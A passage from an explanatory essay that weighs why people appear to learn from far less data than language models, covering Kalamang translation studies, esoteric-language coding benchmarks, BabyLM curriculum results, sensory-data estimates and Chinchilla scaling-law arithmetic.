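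In 2024, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested how well models could translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet, using a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. One person learned from the same materials. On chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shares with a reference translation, the best model reached 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person reached 51.6 and 57.0. Google then reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

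Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which part of the book was doing the work. They separated its translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to a smaller version of Gemini 1.5. These are its scores on a variant of chrF that also considers word order:

| What the model received | English into Kalamang | Kalamang into English |
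|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. So the model learned mostly by matching sentences and made little use of the stated rules, even though one rule can replace many examples for a reader who can apply it. This may be partly because the book describes Kalamang for linguists, not learners.

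Aycock and colleagues also criticise the human side of the comparison. The person may have learned some Kalamang from the test questions. In Google's study, the same kind of non-fluent learner rated both the model's translations and their own. If anything, these flaws would make the person's results look better. The test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, too few to establish whether the person or the model learned better.

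The same researchers then took a small translation model that already knew other languages and trained it further on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the book. Its translations into Kalamang scored within 0.2 points of Gemini's when Gemini had the whole book. Unlike Gemini's reading, this training changed the model's parameters, so a pretrained model can acquire a modest, lasting skill from about a thousand examples.

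*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a model only on artificial languages, so it had no prior knowledge of real ones. Each training sequence used a new language, so the only thing worth learning was how to pick up a language. The paper then tested the model on text in real languages without changing its parameters. A model that gives every possible byte the same probability needs eight bits for each byte of text. After a million bytes, this model needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. A million bytes of English is about 170,000 words, or some 85 hours of listening at Patel's rate. The model is hard to compare with a child, because predicting text is much less than understanding it, and a child with that much experience isn't talking yet. The experiment does show that ordinary training can produce a fast learner of languages without teaching it any real language, if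 the training data reward learning itself.

People and models also share some patterns when they learn artificial grammars from examples. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), both improved over successive blocks of trials, and both did better on the same one of the two grammars.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Patel illustrates human efficiency with an educated adult who picks up a new programming language without a hundred teachers. Several tests now measure whether models can do something similar. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, and Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. In its simplest test, a model gets the language's documentation and a problem, and the output of the model's program must match the right answer byte for byte.

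By June 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* reported that six coding agents, all able to run and test their programs, scored from 5% to 98.8% in Brainfuck, from 5% to 100% in Befunge-98 and from 2.5% to 100% in Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. The agents scored similarly to one another on tests in mainstream languages. An agent's scores in familiar languages are therefore a poor guide to how fast it adapts to an unfamiliar one.

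The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the code in the strange language. This is very direct transfer, because the agent reduces the new skill to a translation problem in a language it already knows. Human programmers do similar things, and Geary would say people learn algebra this way too. But an agent that generates Brainfuck from Python may not have learned to write Brainfuck. These languages are also only partly unfamiliar, since Brainfuck dates from 1993 and enthusiasts have discussed it online ever since.

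In 2024, the Chinese company Huawei introduced Cangjie, a programming language for practical use. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) compared three ways of teaching it to a model. A model that looked things up in the documentation and tried out code as it worked did significantly better than one that received further training on Cangjie. It also did better than one that automatically received relevant passages. The method depends on good documentation and useful error messages, and the experiment covers only one language. Still, it suggests that temporary learning can work better than lasting learning when both have the same scarce material.

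### Learning that lasts

All the fast learning in these tests happened in context, except when the small translation model learned Kalamang, so Astra would have to learn the same game again in a new session. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Opus 5 did not improve across attempts when the researchers removed its record of earlier ones. ARC Prize measured only first encounters, so its results don't reflect people's ability to remember a game afterwards.

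Saved notes are a partial remedy, and a developer can copy them to any number of models. But a model has to reread its notes each time, which takes extra compute, and bad notes can do lasting harm, as the rule against fusing gems did. For one model in *Learn2Play Bench*, a plain record of every earlier attempt worked better than methods that summarized the record as lessons.

Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, tried updating the parameters during play. They trained a small network on recordings of people playing some of the *ARC-AGI-3* games, then ran it on recordings of games that were not in its training data. For each move, the network predicted the next screen, compared its prediction with what happened, and adjusted all of its 35 million parameters. The researchers tracked 69 game rules, such as that a certain tile rotates whatever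 lands on it, and counted how many times each rule had to operate in the recordings before the network's predictions of its effect became and stayed at least 80% accurate.

The network reached that standard for four in five rules, half of them within about 80 occurrences. Without updates it reached the standard for only one in seven, and without the earlier training on other games, about half. After seeing one move upwards, it could predict the first move to the left, so it was not just memorising. People cleared the first level of one *ARC-AGI-3* game in fewer than five moves, so they must have needed far fewer than 80 occurrences.

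Using the network to choose moves tripled the score of a simple exploring program, from 0.15% to 0.46%. Even with perfect predictions, the program scored only 1.4%, because it had no way to work out the goal of a game. Onoda and colleagues' network is a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and a larger one might learn from fewer occurrences.

### Does a rich prior settle the matter?

One reading of these results is that a rich prior and the ability to adapt in context are enough for learning at human speed. The games are evolutionarily novel in Sutskever's sense, people learn them quickly, and Astra learns them in half as many moves. If learning a novel skill quickly shows that a learner has a good general learning algorithm, then Astra must have a better one than people. Yet developers train such models by the same slow adjustment of parameters that Sutskever criticized. An algorithm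 that needs a lot of data can evidently produce a model that learns its next task from very little, which weakens the inference from "people learn new skills fast" to "people have better machine learning".

A defender of Sutskever can reply that this still leaves the question of where the prior came from. The testers built theirs from whatever they inherited and one lifetime's experience, while frontier models needed vastly more text than anyone could read. In-context learning is also arguably a learning algorithm itself, produced by training. *Learning to Learn a Language* is a clear example, because its model starts on a real language with little except a way of learning it. On that view, in-context learning may now rival human learning on short tasks, but the training algorithm that builds the prior is still far worse than the human one.

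The other reading is that in-context learning is limited to what fits in the context and doesn't last, and that teaching a model a lasting new skill still takes far more data than teaching a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel grants for the sake of argument that pretraining may just be a way to catch up with evolution. He then asks why it still takes hundreds of experts to teach each new skill, and points to job ads for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. We would conclude that something was wrong with a student who needed hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to learn to format a document.

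Patel thinks better data explains most recent progress. As further evidence, he says that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He thinks the gap is small because copying training data from a rival's answers is much easier than copying its methods.

But the amount of training material companies buy doesn't show how much a model needs. A developer wants its model to handle nearly every securities filing that any customer might request, on the first try, and one trained model can then serve everyone. Patel himself says that the cost of inefficient training is spread over billions of sessions, so developers have little reason to find out how few examples would do. The Kalamang result, where about 1,200 sentence pairs produced a lasting but modest skill, shows that the minimum can be far lower than "hundreds of experts" suggests. Patel published his essay in June 2026,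 before the large jumps in *ARC-AGI-3* scores. Those jumps don't contradict his point about training, but they make it matter less in practice for any task that a model can learn from a manual and some trial and error.

Researchers could test the remaining claim directly by teaching people and a pretrained model the same new skill with the same materials, letting the model update its parameters, and testing them all a month later without notes. Onoda and colleagues' results suggest that people would do better than a model trained with today's methods, as does the Cangjie experiment, in which further training helped less than looking things up. However, neither experiment included people learning under the same conditions.

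## Can teaching, a body or rich sensory input explain the gap?

A model in pretraining learns from examples it didn't choose, whereas people can ask a teacher, decide what to try next, and draw on years of sights and sounds that word counts leave out. Any of these advantages could let a person learn from fewer examples without having a better learning algorithm.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A potter wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature at which a new glaze melts, and knows only that it is between 0 and 1,000. If the potter tests random temperatures, narrowing the range to a degree takes about 2,000 firings, because the earlier results already predict the outcome of nearly every new one. If the potter chooses each temperature, ten firings are enough, since each can halve the remaining range (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If a colleague who knows the answer picks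 the temperatures, two firings are enough, one just below the melting point and one just above. The potter could reason the same way in all three cases.

### What a teacher hands over

Schoolchildren learn in a few lessons to write an unknown quantity as a letter, a practice European mathematicians settled on only around 1600, after centuries of writing many of their equations out in words. In most species, animals pass on only their genes. People also pass on a condensed version of what they have worked out, much as developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one, which they call distillation.

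A rough calculation suggests how much culture could matter. If a brain adjusts its connections twice a second, it makes about 1.3 billion rounds of adjustment in 20 years, while natural selection gets one round per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns reaches the next, culture passes on more than 100,000 rounds. This treats one round of adjustment in a brain as equal to one round of selection, and nobody knows the true ratio. But culture would still be far ahead if a round of adjustment were worth only a thousandth as much.

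Other animals benefit much less from one another's discoveries. In 2012 Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues gave groups of children aged three and four, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and releasing a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and after 53 hours no capuchin had. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children told one another what to do, copied one another and shared their rewards, and those who received the most help got furthest. The chimpanzees also had neighbours to copy, so the children's ability to teach and be taught probably mattered as much as the lessons themselves. That ability could reasonably count as part of how people learn.

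In *Language and Experience* (2025), Colas, Mills and colleagues measured how much a few sentences of advice help. They had 120 people play coloured-square games like those that EMPA, the program with built-in assumptions about games, had learned. A third learned only by playing. The others could also read advice from an earlier player, either a person or a computer program. Advice from a person cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25.

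The program learned from advice as well. It works much like EMPA, but extends Bayes' rule to cover what others tell it:

P(rules | play, advice) ∝ P(play | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules)

A language model estimates the middle term, which is the probability that someone who believed those rules would have written that advice. A warning against yellow, for example, raises the probability of rules in which yellow is deadly. With human advice, the program's median number of attempts fell from 2.5 to 1.25.

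Advice helped most when it named a danger or a hidden mechanism. In four of the games, players who received a warning died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped people little in games that depend on quick reactions, and it sometimes did harm. One person and one run of the program were wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided the blocks completely for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times in that period.

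Colas and colleagues also ran chains of ten programs, in which each program played with two lives and then wrote a message for the next. Performance rose along the chain in every game that the first program had not already mastered. In two games it sometimes declined. In one of them, this happened because a message could describe only one of two workable strategies and steered later players away from the other.

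Halving the number of attempts is a small gain compared with a gap of thousands, although advice couldn't save many attempts in games that take only four to learn. The bigger problem for the teaching explanation is that the program gained about as much from advice as people did. Once its designers had supplied suitable assumptions, ordinary Bayesian updating was enough for it to use a stranger's tips.

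### Do models learn better from a syllabus?

If good teaching explains people's speed, models should also improve when someone arranges their lessons. Researchers have tested this repeatedly in BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, one allowing less than 100 million words of training text and the other less than 10 million. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a child has heard by age 13.

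In the first contest, 13 of the 31 teams tried a curriculum, making it the most popular approach. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that they sorted text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity, and how hard a sentence was for another model to predict. Some gradually enlarged the vocabulary or made the training task harder. One curriculum entry did well, but most brought no consistent improvement, and the organisers gave an award to a thorough study of curricula that found no widespread benefit.

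The pattern has largely held since. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were again the most popular approach, but that the best entries changed the network's design or its training objective. The 2026 contest added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. For that track, *Language Exposure Matters* (Hwang, Edman and Fraser, 2026) compared two orderings of the same text. One mixed the three languages throughout, and the other began with a single language and then moved to an equal mixture. Mixing scored higher in all 15 comparisons, by as much as 3.3 points. Hwang and colleagues trained each model only once, so any single difference could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all 15.

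Some orderings do help. In a separate Chinese contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a model that started on short sequences and worked up to long ones averaged 60.99 on tests of language understanding, compared with 59.70 for a similar model without the curriculum. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the text that three curricula had used up to the point of their models' best scores and trained on it again in shuffled order. This beat ordinary random training, so part of the benefit came from leaving out difficult material, but keeping the curriculum order did better still. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) fairly calls the overall evidence mixed.

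Better material has helped more than better ordering. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, had a language model summarise the contest's English text, much as a textbook author might for a student, and translate it into the other two languages. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised their score by 11 points, and their model was leading the multilingual track when they submitted it.

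Orderings that respond to the learner also do better than fixed ones. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review this research in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and find that sorting text by hand doesn't consistently help, while choosing a model's practice material according to what it finds difficult helps substantially. One 2025 winner hid words for the model to guess and concentrated on the ones it found hard to predict. A good tutor also watches where a pupil struggles, although Bazin and colleagues note doubts about whether anything like this happens when a child learns.

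Adding a teacher has not yet beaten training on text alone. In 2025 the BabyLM contest introduced a track in which a small model learns partly from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model finished a story and the larger one graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. This entry scored 37.6 on the contest's combined measure, compared with 37.3 for the organisers' own interactive model and 43.5 for their best model trained only on text.

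These results count against one part of the teaching account, the idea that a well-chosen order makes learning fast. They provide little evidence about the value of explanation, because models this small can hardly use explanations. The results also concern language, which children learn mostly without a syllabus. The LessWrong post that Byrnes answered gives this as a reason to doubt that curricula matter much for people, and adds that adults become fluent faster by immersion than in a classroom. Neither point applies to algebra, which hardly anyone learns by immersion.

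BabyLM has also shown that models can learn to recognize grammatical sentences from relatively little text. The first contest's winner preferred the grammatical sentence in 85% of pairs on BLiMP, a test that pairs correct sentences with nearly identical faulty ones. Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 84%. For this narrow skill, the usual models are evidently trained on thousands of times more text than they need. But the winner went through its text more than 450 times, and Bazin and colleagues object that an infant hears each sentence once. The contest has since limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

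### Choosing what to look at

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to move itself in order to learn from what it sees. They raised ten pairs of kittens with little or no chance to look around while walking, then put each pair in a small carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same view of the striped walls. After about 30 hours, the kittens that had walked put out their paws as a surface approached and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did not put out their paws, and they chose at random between the side with the apparent drop and the shallow side.

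The two kittens in each pair had received nearly the same images, so the amount of visual input would not have predicted the difference. But the passengers caught up after about two days of moving freely in a lit room, which suggests that they had only a fairly small step left to learn, linking what they saw to how they stepped. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in the 1980s that kittens that could not walk about but could watch moving toy cars also learned to avoid the drop. The passengers may therefore have learned little because nothing they saw mattered to them.

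The views a learner gets by handling objects can be better training data, even for a neural network. In 2018 Sven Bambach, Linda Smith and colleagues recorded what toddlers and their parents saw while they played with the same toys, and trained the same kind of network on each set of images. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys better. Toddlers have short arms and hold things close to their faces, so even without planning it, they often see a toy fill their view and appear at a wide range of sizes and angles.

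People can also deliberately choose useful examples to learn from. In 2008, Rui Castro, Robert Nowak and colleagues gave adults a version of the potter's problem, in which they had to find the boundary between two categories along a single scale. People who chose which examples to ask about learned better and faster than people who got random ones, but they gained less from choosing than a computer using the best strategy does.

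Choosing examples doesn't always bring such gains. In 2005 Sanjoy Dasgupta showed that for some simple problems, a learner who chooses every example needs nearly as many as one who doesn't. This happens when one category is rare, because choosing well helps only after the learner has found a first instance of it. A program that has never scored a point in a video game has a similar problem.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the essayist Gwern Branwen accepts that active learning could in theory explain the whole gap, but doubts that children do it well. Children watch the same video hundreds of times, and they often explore a new game more or less at random. Branwen spent weeks as a child making Mario jump into the first pit because the sound was funny, and asks how anyone could waste so much time and still learn faster than a machine.

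But repetition can help children learn. In 2011 Jessica Horst and colleagues read stories containing invented words to three-year-olds. Some children heard the same story repeatedly, while others heard different stories that used the new words equally often. The children who heard one story repeatedly remembered the words much better. Infants are also selective about what they watch. Celeste Kidd and colleagues found in 2012 that babies of seven and eight months tend to look away from sequences of events that are very predictable or very surprising, and look longest at those in between. Neither experiment shows anything close to a thousandfold saving, but together they make children's choices look less foolish than Branwen suggests.

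Branwen objects to embodiment on the grounds that training on robot data has produced no transfer to other tasks. The example is Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that learned to play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Robots have instead benefited from models trained on text and images. But Gato learned from recordings of other agents and never chose an action in training, which makes it more like the kitten in the basket than the one in the harness. Its results are good evidence that adding robot recordings to the training data doesn't give a model common sense, but weaker evidence about what acting for oneself contributes.

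Children with very limited movement provide a more direct test. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested nearly a hundred children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles and leaves many patients unable ever to walk. Their intelligence scores were similar to those of their healthy siblings and of other children. So a person doesn't need to crawl or climb to become a good general learner. These children could still choose where to look and what to ask, and the experiments on choosing suggest that this helps learning more than movement does.

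### How much do the eyes take in?

People who think the gap is an illusion often point to vision. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has already received more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. The LessWrong post sets out the calculation. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, LeCun credits each fibre with 10 bytes a second, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds:

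2 million fibres × 10 bytes × 58 million seconds ≈ 1,150 terabytes

A training text of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 20 terabytes, so the child has taken in 57 times as much data. Patel's word count gives the opposite result, with the model far ahead.

The post's author corrects several of these figures and extends the total to age 12. Measurements on guinea pigs' eyes suggest about 10 *bits* a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% and does not double the total. That leaves about 12 million bits a second:

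12 million bits × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes

On the other side, large open models now train on up to 40 trillion tokens. A token is about four characters long and carries roughly four bits of information once we allow for how predictable text is:

40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 20 terabytes

This matches LeCun's 20 terabytes only by coincidence, since LeCun counted storage space for a quarter as many tokens. The child now has 15 times as much data as the model. With 200 trillion tokens, at the upper end of Patel's figures for frontier models, the ratio would fall to 3.

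But the two figures aren't comparable, because the text figure allows for predictability while the visual figure still counts most of what repeats from one minute to the next. Branwen's example is a person who sits in a room looking at a screen, whose eyes keep sending signals although almost nothing changes. Vision models represent a whole image with a few hundred tokens. If a child takes in one new image every waking second, at 250 tokens each, the total by age 12 is 50 billion tokens, or one eight-hundredth of the text corpus. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel similarly estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood for all the senses together.

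An even stricter count would include only what people can act on. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated from tasks such as typing and video games that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. At that rate, a twelve-year-old has used 250 megabytes. Depending on what counts as data, the estimates range from 250 megabytes to 300 terabytes, a factor of more than a million. No such total can show whether a child has had more or less experience than a model until someone establishes how much of the signal a learner can use.

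Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also count the pictures that frontier models train on. In BabyLM, adding pictures has not made up for a shortage of words. No entry in the 2024 track for text and images beat the organisers' models, and the only entry in 2025 averaged 19.9 against the organisers' 31.1. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the pre-processed images they supplied held entrants back. Captioned still images are also a poor substitute for what a child sees.

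### Growing up without sight or hearing

If the volume of sensory data made people efficient learners, those who receive much less of it should learn much more slowly. Byrnes thinks vision accounts for more than 99% of what the senses send to the brain, though this figure is from memory. The ears together have about 60,000 nerve fibres and the eyes have 2 million, so vision must be a very large share unless touch contributes far more than people usually assume. If Byrnes is right, a twelve-year-old who was born blind has received around 3 terabytes of sensory data, less than the text corpus even on the count most favourable to the senses.

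Blind children still learn language and mathematics well. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who had worked out a sensible meaning even for the verb "look". When her mother asked her to look at something, she explored it with her hands, but when asked to touch it she only tapped it. In 2018 Shipra Kanjlia, Lisa Feigenson and Marina Bedny found that adults blind from birth judged the number of sounds they heard as precisely as blindfolded sighted people did. In both groups, people who judged number more precisely tended to be better at arithmetic. Three of the mathematicians whom Amalric scanned were blind.

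Jeffery Braden's large 1994 review found that deaf people score about as well as hearing people on nonverbal reasoning tests, though lower on verbal tests. Patel makes a stronger claim, that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens and are still fully general intelligences. The low token count is doubtful for people who grow up with sign language, since a deaf child in a signing family sees a complete language all day. Ursula Bellugi and Susan Fischer found in 1972 that a sign takes about twice as long as a spoken word, but that signers tell a story about as fast as speakers because each sign carries more information.

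The evidence on people who are both deaf and blind is much thinner. Helen Keller, the best-known case, earned a university degree, but she had 19 months of sight and hearing before she lost both. Many conditions that cause deafblindness from birth also damage the brain, so group averages wouldn't isolate the effect of missing input. Keller's case does show how fast a child can learn through touch alone. When her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand in 1887, Keller was six and communicated only through some gestures of her own. Within a few months she knew several hundred words.

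People who lack most of the usual sensory input can therefore still become good general learners. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people need little text because they have seen so much. A weaker version of the idea could still be true. Sight, hearing and touch all carry information about the same world, so any one of them, along with language, may be enough to learn about objects, causes and other people.

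### Which of these accounts reaches algebra and code?

Vision and movement can help explain how children learn about objects and space, and some of that knowledge is useful later. In 2008 Susan Wagner Cook, Zachary Mitchell and Susan Goldin-Meadow taught schoolchildren to solve problems such as 4 + 3 + 6 = __ + 6. Children who swept one hand under each side of the equation, to show that the two sides should be equal, kept most of what they learned four weeks later, while those who only said the strategy aloud lost most of it. Movement can evidently make a lesson last, but people who have never seen an equation or never walked also learn mathematics, so neither sight nor walking can be essential to learning it quickly.

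Choosing what to try applies more directly to programming, because running code shows the result immediately. A beginner who isn't sure what a line does can change it and run the program again. Models trained with reinforcement learning also learn from the results of their own attempts, but developers still have them attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. The opportunity to experiment is therefore not enough for fast learning, which depends on how well the learner picks the next experiment and how much it learns from the result.

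For mathematics, teaching is the strongest of the three explanations. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated through gestures they had developed at home. They had jobs, used money and lived among people who count. But when they showed on their fingers how many things they had seen, they were reliable only up to three, and above that they were only approximately right. Despite ordinary human brains and decades of everyday experience, they had not acquired the exact larger numbers that most children learn from a memorised list of number words. This fits Geary's view that school subjects need deliberate instruction.

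Once students have some instruction, improving it makes a smaller difference. Kurt VanLehn reviewed dozens of experiments in 2011 and found that students with a human tutor scored about 0.8 standard deviations above students without one, which puts the average tutored student ahead of nearly four in five untutored students.

Teaching is a weak explanation for the gap because frontier models have read the same textbooks as students, and many thousands more. Culture explains why a pupil today learns algebra faster than its inventors did, but not why the pupil needs fewer worked examples than a model that has the inventors' conclusions, the textbooks and the solutions to the exercises. Developers also pay experts to write out their reasoning for models. If teaching still gives people an advantage, it must be because they learn more from each explanation than models do.

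There is evidence that people with little experience learn better from teaching than models with little training do. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM entries with instructions and examples, but concluded that models with so little training can't reliably learn that way. They cite 2022 research that found the circuits a model needs for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even at Patel's rate, a three-year-old has heard at most about 35 million words, yet can follow a spoken explanation of a new game. Teaching can't account for that difference, because a learner must be able to follow explanations before it can benefit from them. The amount of training needed does depend on the data. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained small transformers on picture puzzles, and the models learned to pick up a rule in context from 640,000 short sequences in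 which that ability was the main thing worth learning.

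## Is the brain's learning rule better, or is the brain just larger?

A three-year-old can follow an explanation that a model trained on the same amount of language can't, so people seem to learn more from what they are told. The brain may change its connections by a better rule, as Sutskever suspects, or it may have more connections to change. The effect of size is easier to check, because AI developers have measured how a model's size affects the amount of data it needs.

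### Twenty times as many connections

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses and that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large. The LessWrong post that Byrnes answered uses 150 trillion synapses and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times as large. Both ratios are rough because AI companies keep their parameter counts secret.

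The gap in size between models and the brain used to be far wider. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters, less than one five-hundredth of the number of synapses in the brain. Models have since grown nearly thirtyfold by Patel's figure, but developers did not use the extra size to train on less data. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and frontier models now train on tens or hundreds of trillions.

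The LessWrong post explains why evolution might have favored larger brains over more data. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text. An animal can't get more data than its lifetime provides, but it can grow more connections if it can find the food to run them. We should therefore expect a brain to have an enormous number of connections and little data even if its learning rule is ordinary.

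### What the scaling law allows

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to how badly each one predicted the next token:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The term with N is the error from a model being too small, and the term with D is the error from too little data. A and B are constants, and the fitted exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Researchers call this formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it.

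Patel's objection to the size explanation is that the terms simply add up. However large a model gets, the data term stays where it was. To see how much data size can save, start from a model that makes the best use of its computing budget. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so under a fixed budget, making N 1% larger means making D 1% smaller. That lowers the size term by a% of itself and raises the data term by b% of itself. At the best split, these two effects cancel:

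a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) times the data term. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so a smaller dataset, D′, can give the same total error if its data term makes up the whole amount:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Solving for the saving gives:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in size. By the same formula, a model 20 times larger, about the size of a brain, needs 4.5 times less data, and one 1,000 times larger needs 7.3 times less. Even if size accounts for the full 8.5 times, the low estimate of the gap in words between people and frontier models only falls from 50,000 times to about 6,000 times.

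Later corrections to the exponents don't strengthen the size explanation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. Its corrected exponents, 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, lower the maximum saving to about 7.1-fold. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the exponents barely change whichever counts are used. For infinite size to give a thousandfold saving with the data exponent at 0.28, the size exponent would have to be about 0.047, a seventh of the measured value.

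The data saved by enlarging a model depends on how small it was for its training data. The Chinchilla law gives a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers who want a model that is cheap to run often use about 2,000. Such a model is 100 times smaller than the Chinchilla size for its data. Making it infinitely large would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 300, or 150 with the corrected exponents. Size may therefore explain a good part of why small models need so much data, including any that have to fit on a car's onboard computer. Patel's figure of 5 trillion parameters and a training run of 100 trillion tokens give 20 tokens per parameter, so the smaller saving from that starting point applies to frontier models.

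### Far outside the measured range

The obvious weakness in Patel's calculation is that nobody measured the scaling law anywhere near the brain's ratio of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratios behind 24 published scaling laws. Hoffmann's runs covered 0.036 to 341 tokens per parameter. A person with 200 million tokens of language and 100 trillion synapses has 0.000002 tokens per synapse, about 18,000 times below the bottom of that range. Counting what the other senses take in as 100 billion tokens raises the ratio to 0.001, still 36 times below the range.

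The law already fit poorly at the lowest ratios of tokens to parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter out of their main fit because the law described them so badly. Some of these runs had errors up to 70% higher than models that used similar computing power. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models and showed that a fit made at only one or a few ratios can be badly wrong at others, because the effects of size and data change together and the fit can't separate them. Hoffmann's runs varied enough to pass their test, but that doesn't make the law reliable thousands of times outside the range it was fitted to.

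Kim and colleagues trained models under conditions somewhat closer to the brain's, with many parameters and little data. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, coincidentally the number that Patel assumes for a person. The Chinchilla law recommends about 10 million parameters for that much text, but Kim's models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion and went through the text many times. With the usual settings, the models overfitted, meaning they learned quirks of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

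Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual amount, and at that setting larger models always did better. But the improvement levelled off, and Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model trained this way would match the standard method with 2.29 times as much data. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models raised the estimated limit to 5.17 times, and an actual average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each reached 3.75 times.

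These gains add to some of the savings from size, because the standard models in the comparison were also far larger than the law recommends. Multiplying 8.5 by 5.17 gives a generous total of about 44, a large improvement in method but far short of thousands.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that the terms add. If they do, cutting the training text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the error of small and large models by the same amount. Between 72 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the increase grew with model size, so Patel's 8.5 probably overstates what size alone can do in that range.

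Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found much the same when they trained hundreds of models on repeated text. In their simplest formula, the overfitting penalty is proportional to the number of repeats multiplied by the number of parameters per distinct token. Strong weight decay reduced that penalty by about 70%. A brain has about 500,000 synapses for every word a person has heard, so by this formula it should overfit severely whenever it goes over the same material again. People do benefit from rereading, so either the formula fails at ratios far below the brain's, or brains have something that works much better than weight decay. In the second case, the brain's size would help only because its learning rule can make use of it.

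The LessWrong post describes another way to get more from a fixed amount of text, which is to teach a model to write new documents related to the ones it already has. Models trained on the mixture of real and generated text got up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. Like ensembles, this method needs less data but more computation. The direct test would be to train a brain-sized network on a childhood's worth of experience, which nobody has done. One commenter under the post expects computers that can handle models with a quadrillion parameters, ten times Patel's figure for the brain, within three to five years.

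### Catapulting

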